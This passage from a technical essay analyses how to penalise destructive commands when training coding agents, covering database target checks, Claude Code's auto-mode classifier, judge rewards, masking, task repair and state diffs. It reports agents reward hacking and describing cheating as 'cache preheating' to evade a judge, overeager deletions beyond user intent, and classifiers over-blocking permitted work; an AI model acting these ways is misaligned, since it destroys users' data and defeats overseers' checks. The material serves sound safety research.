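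For PostgreSQL, the checker should wait until the transaction ends and penalise a harmful drop only if the agent committed it. Even a rolled-back drop can delay other users' queries on a busy production server, because PostgreSQL locks the table until the transaction ends.

### Why a "test" label isn't enough

A label such as `test` often describes the agent's settings rather than the database. In the web framework Ruby on Rails, the variable `RAILS_ENV` can be set to `test`, but Heroku's *Rails database connection behavior* explains that, since version 4.1, Rails uses the address in `DATABASE_URL` whatever `RAILS_ENV` is. Tests will therefore run against the production database if `DATABASE_URL` contains its address.

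Checking the address for a familiar word is only a little better. DatabaseCleaner, a tool that empties databases between tests, refuses to run on remote ones. Its *safeguard.rb* treats an address as local if it contains `localhost` or `127.0.0.1` anywhere, so `postgres://db.example.com/localhost_copy` passes. Another version of DatabaseCleaner's check compares only the server's name, which fixes this mistake. It would still accept `localhost` when a developer has set up a tunnel from that address to production, and it would also refuse a disposable container whose network name is `db` unless the developer configured an exception.

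Rails also stores a label inside the database. The code in APIdock's *check_protected_environments!* stops a destructive task if the database belongs to a protected environment or if the stored label differs from the current environment. The label is stronger evidence because it belongs to the target, but copying the data copies the label too. makandra's *How to avoid ActiveRecord::EnvironmentMismatchError on "rails db:drop"* describes the resulting false positive, in which Rails refuses to drop a development database after a developer loads a copy of the staging data into it. The check also does nothing when someone runs a destructive action from the application or its console, according to The Ruby Toolbox's *rails_db_guard*.

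*Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases*, a post on the Rails forum, suggests comparing the connection's settings with those of the protected environments instead. A copied label wouldn't affect this comparison, but Rails would need the production settings on the machine where the command runs.

Some guards apply stricter rules to targets they identify as production. *Destructive action coverage*, part of the documentation for the agent-security tool Grith, says that the tool normally holds a `DROP TABLE` for a person to review, but denies it if the target appears to be production. The tool checks for an address at one of several managed database services, or a word such as `prod` or `live` in the command's arguments or the working folder. Stricter treatment of production is sensible, but these signs don't prove that the target is production. Companies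 also keep test databases on managed services, and a folder called `live-chat` might be enough to make the tool deny a test reset.

Credentials are stronger evidence because the server enforces them. MySQL requires the `DROP` privilege for every table a user drops. If the agent's account has that privilege only on the test server, a drop sent to the wrong server fails, whatever the databases are called. Network separation works similarly. After its 2010 accident, GitHub planned to make the production servers unreachable from the test machine. The harness's record is the best basis for an exception. If the harness started the database server during the rollout and the agent is connected to that server, the agent can normally reset it safely.

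### One `DROP TABLE`, two servers

Suppose two agents run the same command before a test:

```
psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "DROP TABLE users"
```

The harness has started a PostgreSQL container for the first agent and set `DATABASE_URL` to the container's address. The second agent works in a folder with an old `.env` file, and its shell has loaded the production address from that file. The production database is called `app_test` because the company built its product on a prototype's database and never renamed it.

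| Step | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the statement | Drops `users` | Drops `users` |
| Find the settings | From the harness | From the old `.env` file |
| Confirm the target | `app_test` on the container | `app_test` on the company's main server |
| Check the records | The harness started this server three minutes ago | The server is on the production list |
| Check the request and permanence | Resetting test data, permanent | Resetting test data, permanent |
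| Verdict | Allow | Penalise |

A rule that relied on the database's name would allow both commands. If the second server were on neither list, the right verdict would be "review".

In training, the exception for databases created during the rollout would cover every database in the sandbox, including any that stands in for production, because all of them are new. The trainer therefore has to record which server stands in for production and give it separate credentials. In some rollouts, the trainer can leave those credentials in an old `.env` file to reproduce the second agent's situation.

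Unlike the plain rule, a penalty limited by target gives the agent a reason to check which database it is connected to before dropping a table. Suppose `DATABASE_URL` points to the simulated production server in 5% of rollouts, and the penalty for a harmful drop is 1 point. An agent that never checks loses an average of 0.05 points per rollout, while one that checks and stops when the connection is wrong avoids the penalty.

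## Checking flagged commands and grading outcomes

Rules limited by path or target return "review" when they can't determine what a command would destroy. To settle these cases, the trainer can have a second checker examine each flagged command before subtracting any points, or stop judging commands and grade what the agent left behind. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from tools that guard agents in live use or from training against cheating, so it applies to deletion penalties only by analogy.

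### Claude Code's two-stage check

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's permission with a classifier, a language model with instructions about what to block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. Fixed rules allow read-only tools and file edits inside the project folder.
2. For everything else, including shell commands, the classifier gives a one-word answer: block or allow. Its instructions are to block if in doubt.
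3. If the answer is to block, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons step by step before answering.
4. If the answer is still to block, the harness refuses the command, gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations because an agent could use them to argue for a dangerous action. It also leaves out tool output, which might contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, a version without the user's messages missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

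Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' work. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had tried to help but gone further than the user wanted.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| After both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

By these figures, the second stage withdraws about 95% of the wrong blocks and 11% of the correct ones. If one call in a thousand were harmful, it would raise precision, the share of blocks that are correct, from about 1% to 17%. The miss rate is uncertain because it was measured on 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

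In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't asked for a force push. Anthropic tried different instructions to fix this, but none did more good than harm.

Auto mode controls which actions run, and Anthropic doesn't present it as a training reward. After a wrong block, the agent usually has to retry once, and the harness escalates to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A penalty based on the same wrong flag would lower the reward even if the agent then found another way to do the task. A trainer could instead use the classifier to block the command during training and let the agent continue without a penalty.

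According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives the repository's Git status before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which could discard uncommitted work. The same post reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is good evidence against relying on tired human reviewers, but the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it gives no new false-positive rate.

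### Why a stress test found a rate of 19.8%

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests deliberately vague about their targets or scope. The agent had to delete old Git branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. Each request had a fixed list of permitted targets, with similar targets nearby that the agent had to leave alone.

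| | Anthropic's tests | Ji and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions | Tool calls from employees' ordinary work | 111 safe attempts to change something |
| Harmful actions | 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 142 attempts that affected forbidden targets |
| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| Share of harmful actions missed | 17% | 81.0% |

The two sets of figures are compatible. Ordinary work includes many calls that no sensible classifier would block, while Ji and colleagues excluded read-only actions and placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They attribute the gap to this difference in workload and don't claim that Anthropic measured badly. The false-positive rate was also higher for requests about high-risk targets, such as a production queue (34.8%), than for requests about low-risk ones, such as a development queue (9.2%).

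The classifier did not examine 93 of the 253 actions, because they were edits to files inside the project. Of the 160 it examined, it blocked 31.9% of the safe ones and 29.7% of the unsafe ones. On these tasks, a penalty based on its decisions would have been about as informative as one applied at random. A trainer would most want a second check in these cases, because they depend on exactly what the user authorised.

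There is little evidence about deletion in particular. Service restarts account for 13 of the 22 wrong blocks. Only 14 of the safe actions came from the two tasks about deleting branches and stored files, and the classifier wrongly blocked three of those 14.

Adding a second checker can also make false positives more common. In auto mode, the second stage can only withdraw a block. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested the opposite arrangement, where a request goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. On 1,215 access requests, one model wrongly approved a single request and wrongly refused 10 of the 767 lawful ones. Requiring a second model's approval as well eliminated the wrong approval but caused another 171 lawful requests to be refused.

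A checker can fail to give a verdict. In another of Jing and colleagues' tests, a 9-billion-parameter model had to report its findings in a structured format. It produced no usable decision for 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run, and the software blocked all of those cases. Forcing the output into a fixed schema solved the problem. A trainer who counted an unusable verdict as a confirmed violation would penalise agents for the checker's formatting errors.

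### A judge that loses points for false accusations

A trainer can also teach the checker itself to avoid false positives. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a judge model that reads a whole rollout and reports which items on a list of bad practices apply. People had already annotated the rollouts used to train it. If $T$ is the set of violations they marked and $P$ the set that the judge reports, the judge's reward is

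$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{|T \cap P|}{|T|} - k\,|P \setminus T| & \text{if there are true violations} \\[2ex] 1 - k\,|P \setminus T| & \text{if there are none} \end{cases}$$

The judge's score is the share of true violations it finds, minus a fixed penalty $k$ for each false report. In a rollout with no violations, the score is 1 minus $k$ for each false report.

Suppose $k$ is 0.2 and an agent has overwritten a colleague's commits, dropped a table the user needed and cleared a build folder. A judge that reports only the overwritten commits scores 0.5. If it also reports the build folder, it scores 0.3. In a rollout where the agent only cleared the build folder, a judge that reports nothing scores 1 and one that reports the deletion scores 0.8.

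The value of $k$ determines how sure the judge should be before it reports anything. Suppose there is one suspicious action, and the chance that it is a real violation is $q$. Reporting it pays better than silence when

$$q > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 0.2$, that threshold is only 17%, so the reward would encourage a judge to report actions that are probably harmless. Setting $k = 1$ raises the threshold to 50%, and $k = 9$ raises it to 90%. The KwaiKAT Team don't give a value for $k$ with the formula. The mix of training examples also matters. If half the annotated rollouts contain a violation but hardly any real rollouts do, the judge will tend to overestimate $q$ and accuse too many agents.

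The team didn't want to rely on fixed rules alone, partly because of the unfair penalties mentioned earlier and partly because an exhaustive set would be complex and generalise poorly. They say training reduced the judge's errors from "superficial keyword matching", the main weakness of a deletion pattern, but they don't report an error rate.

Their list covers how agents diagnose faults, verify fixes and carry out their work, so a trainer would need new items and annotations to judge deletions. The team also discarded ambiguous annotations to give the judge clear examples. For deletions, that would remove many of the cases where the user's permission is in doubt, leaving the judge few examples of them.

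### Leaving rollouts out or repairing the task

If neither a rule nor a judge can settle a case, the trainer can exclude the rollout from the update. The best comparison of excluding rollouts with penalizing them concerns reward hacking, or cheating on the tests. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 Python tasks whose tests had deliberate loopholes. Training ran for 160 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks per step.

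Four versions of the training used the same automatic detector but handled flagged rollouts differently. One gave the rollout a reward of 0. Another excluded it from the update, which is called masking. A stricter version removed the whole task from training. The last left the reward unchanged but repaired the task's tests so that the trick would stop working, then applied the repair to similar tasks.

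| After a flag | Rollouts that cheated during training | New tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Remove the task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Set the reward to 0 | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Mask the rollout | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the task | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Before this training, the model solved 24.2% of the new tasks. Repair worked best, but on single attempts it succeeded only slightly more often than masking (19.7% versus 18.0%). Each version appears to have had only one training run, so some of the differences could be luck.

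The penalty had many false positives because the detector reran each program in a clean sandbox with a time limit, and slow but correct programs exceeded it. Lu and colleagues report that this version removed the reward from more than ten times as many correct solutions as cheating ones.

In a separate run, a language model judged only the code, without the comments or reasoning. It wrongly penalised 5.6% of correct solutions, or about 86 for every cheat it caught, which is a precision of roughly 1%. Precision was this low partly because the penalty had nearly eliminated cheating. The trained model still solved 39.2% of the new tasks, which suggests that training can work despite very low precision if the penalty affects only a small share of correct work. A plain deletion rule may also affect a small share overall, but it penalises every correct solution in tasks that need the flagged command.

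Letting the judge read the agent's reasoning caused a different problem, because the agent learned to describe its cheating as routine engineering. For example, it called loading stored answers "cache preheating". Cheating averaged 39.6% of rollouts, and after step 67 the judge caught less than 1% of it. An agent under a deletion penalty could similarly learn to describe every folder it deletes as temporary. Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the classifier would matter even more in training, where the agent gets thousands of chances to find a persuasive excuse.

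Masking a successful cleanup still changes the agent's habits. In the earlier group of four attempts, two succeeded with a cleanup command, one succeeded without it and one failed. If the trainer masks both cleanup attempts and recalculates the average from the other two, the success without cleanup has an advantage of +0.5, the failure has −0.5 and the masked attempts have no effect. A penalty of 0.5 produced the same advantages. If the task requires the deletion, masking removes every success from the group and leaves nothing to learn from. Lu and colleagues saw a related problem in 18.2% of their groups, where masking left no differences in reward.

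Removing whole tasks is worse because a single false positive is enough to remove a task. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of correct rollouts, a task with 16 correct attempts has a 15% chance of removal each time it comes up. Over ten rounds, the average in this experiment, the chance is about 80%. Lu and colleagues' version had lost 251 of its 256 tasks by step 55. A trainer who removed every task with a flagged deletion would soon have few cleanup tasks left.

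Masking therefore makes most sense for the few rollouts that remain unclear after a proper check.

**How repair handles a false positive.** Lu and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model propose each repair, and their software accepted it only if it passed three tests:

- the task's description and existing checks were intact
- the suspicious solution now failed
- known good solutions still passed

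If the suspicious solution was correct, no fair repair could make it fail while letting equivalent solutions pass. An audit of two runs found that false positives had triggered 448 repair jobs. The software rejected all of them, and no correct solution lost its reward.

A similar repair for deletions could add a check that the user's notes still exist at the end of the task. The rollout that deleted them would have to fail the check, and a good solution that clears the build folder would have to pass. Nobody appears to have tried this. In Lu and colleagues' tasks, the model submitted its changes in a single turn, while a shell agent changes its surroundings over many steps.

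Training tasks are best repaired early. In one run, repair began only after 80 steps, during which the model had learned to cheat. Cheating on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the model still cheated in 85.7% of its attempts at new, unrepaired tasks. By analogy, a destructive habit could survive where the new checks don't apply.

### Grading what was lost

A check that the notes still exist is a simple state diff, which compares the environment before and after the agent acts. To use a state diff as a training reward, the trainer needs a way to copy the environment and a list of what must still be there afterward.

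1. Before the rollout, save a snapshot of the files, Git branches and databases.
2. Mark everything that the agent has to preserve, such as the user's uncommitted edits and the rows of any database that stands in for production. Leave out anything the task asks the agent to remove.
3. Let the agent work, and record which files, branches and tables it creates.
4. Take another snapshot and compare the contents of the marked items.
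5. Subtract a penalty only if a marked item is missing or damaged.

If $K$ is the set of marked items that the agent lost, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} O & \text{if } K \text{ is empty} \\ O - \lambda & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A trainer could also make $\lambda$ depend on how serious the loss is. Anthropic graded real sessions on a harm scale from 0, for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7.

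Suppose an agent has to fix a failing build. It runs `make clean`, edits `src/parser.c`, recompiles, passes the tests and runs `rm -rf /tmp/run-42/x` to remove its temporary files. The Makefile's `clean` recipe deletes the whole `build` folder, where the user also kept a deployment script that Git has no copy of.

| Item | Before | After | Counts as a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled files in `build/` | Present | Rebuilt | No |
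| `build/deploy.sh` | The user's only copy | Missing | Yes |
| `src/parser.c` | Contains the user's uncommitted edit | Contains that edit and the agent's fix | No |
| `/tmp/run-42/x` | Didn't exist | Created and removed by the agent | No |

With a penalty of 0.5, the rollout earns 0.5. If the user had kept the script elsewhere, the rollout would earn 1. The plain `rm -rf` rule gives 0.5 in both cases, because it misses `make clean` and flags the harmless removal of the temporary files.

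Results from a live guard support judging commands by their effects. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox, gives a language model a short report of what changed, and restores a snapshot if the model blocks the command. Caper allows or blocks commands and doesn't set training rewards. Its earlier results showed that the model wrongly blocks far fewer harmless commands when it has the report.

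In a further test, the model had to predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to. It blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands, the same share as with no report. Prediction was no worse at preventing harm, which remained in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 7.8% with observed effects. The clear benefit of observation was therefore fewer false positives.

Snapshots and tracing added only about half a second per allowed command, or 20 seconds for a rollout with 40 commands. A trainer who needs only a final score can take two snapshots per rollout, then replay only the rollouts that lost data to find the responsible command. With two snapshots, an agent is not penalized for deleting a file by mistake if it restores the file exactly, so it has a reason to repair its mistakes.

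The comparison has to cover file contents as well as names. Half of Wu and colleagues' dangerous tasks involve a tool that keeps a file but overwrites its contents. Conversely, a file the agent moved at the user's request is missing from its old path but hasn't been lost.

Checking a database requires comparing its tables and rows before and after the command. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, the command `make migrate` also dropped three tables, and Caper blocked it because the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The file appears to be an SQLite database, which normally keeps its size after a drop until someone runs `VACUUM`. The tool in this case ran it, but otherwise the size might not have changed. An approved migration that removes an old table could also shrink the file without doing any harm.

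**Near misses.** An agent that runs `rm -rf ~/` in a sandbox with an empty home folder loses nothing, so it gets full marks when graded by a state diff. The same happens if a server refuses a `DROP TABLE` because the agent lacks permission. The trainer can catch the first case by putting realistic files in the home folder and other places where a real user would keep them. The second case still requires a rule that penalises attempts on protected targets, such as the path and database rules described earlier.

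**Delayed harm.** An agent might add a line to a Makefile that deletes `src/` the next time someone runs `make clean`. A snapshot taken immediately afterward shows an edited Makefile and no loss. The trainer can catch some of these cases by running the project's usual commands after the agent finishes and then comparing again. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that a command that depends on the time or on chance may behave differently on its next run. Waiting longer helps, but no test can cover every later command.

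A snapshot of the agent's container doesn't include a remote Git server or database, so it can miss a force push that removes a colleague's commits without changing any local file. In training, the trainer can run substitute servers inside the sandbox and include them in the before and after snapshots. Wu and colleagues disabled outside network access and recorded attempts to connect, because restoring the container can't undo a message that has already been sent. A state diff also can't detect a leaked password, because the leak may not change any files.

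A live guard must also decide whether the user wanted a particular loss. When a weaker model in Wu and colleagues' tests received the commands' effects, the share of harmless commands it blocked fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. A trainer can avoid much of this difficulty by writing the task and deciding in advance what must survive.

### Matched tasks in which cleanup pays

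A penalty for lost data doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to clean up. The trainer can change this by making cleanup part of the task and adding a matched version in which careless cleanup does damage.

Suppose both versions ask the agent to clear out an old export folder and create a new export. In the harmless version, the folder contains only old exports. In the risky version, it also contains the user's notes. The agent earns 1 if the new export exists, the old ones are gone and any notes survive. It earns 0 if it leaves the old exports and −1 if it deletes the notes.

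| Behaviour | Harmless version | Risky version | Average, equal mix | Average, nine harmless to one risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes everything without looking | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Leaves the old files | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Looks first and deletes only the old exports | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doing nothing scores badly in either mix. The difference in score between looking first and deleting blindly depends on how common the risky version is. In the nine-to-one mix the difference is only 0.2, so the trainer may want a higher share of risky tasks than the agent would meet in ordinary work.

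The risky version also needs to reward completing the job safely. If it gave 1 to any agent that left the notes alone, an agent that did nothing would average 0.5 across the equal mix and score higher than one that deleted blindly. OpenAI's simulated-user training carried some of this risk of rewarding inaction.

No published training recipe appears to use matched deletion tasks of this kind, but two of the benchmarks already described show how to build them. Wu and colleagues started from 13 projects and created pairs by varying what a tool damages and how it hides the damage. Jing and colleagues placed each of 50 operations in four situations, two that permit it and two that forbid it, so a reviewer that always gives the same answer gets half of them wrong. Three security experts labelled the 200 situations and agreed unanimously on 186, so experts can disagree even when permissions are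 written carefully.

Permission often takes different forms in their two permitted situations, such as a direct grant in one and an accepted handover from a colleague in the other. Training tasks need similar variety. If permission always came as an explicit sentence in the request, an agent might learn to refuse cleanup that the project's written instructions authorise.

The agent must also be able to find out which version it is in. It can list a folder or read a Makefile before acting, but some of Wu and colleagues' tasks hide the damage inside a compiled program that is hard to inspect. Penalising an agent for running such a program would mostly teach it to avoid unfamiliar programs, including harmless ones. Clues can also be too superficial. If the notes are always in a file called `notes.txt`, the agent can learn to spare that name and delete everything else.

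Matched tasks work best before an agent stops cleaning up. If every attempt at the harmless version leaves the old files in place, every reward is 0, and the agent learns nothing from GRPO, which relies on differences in reward between attempts. The trainer would first need to show the agent successful cleanups, for example by training it to imitate recorded ones.
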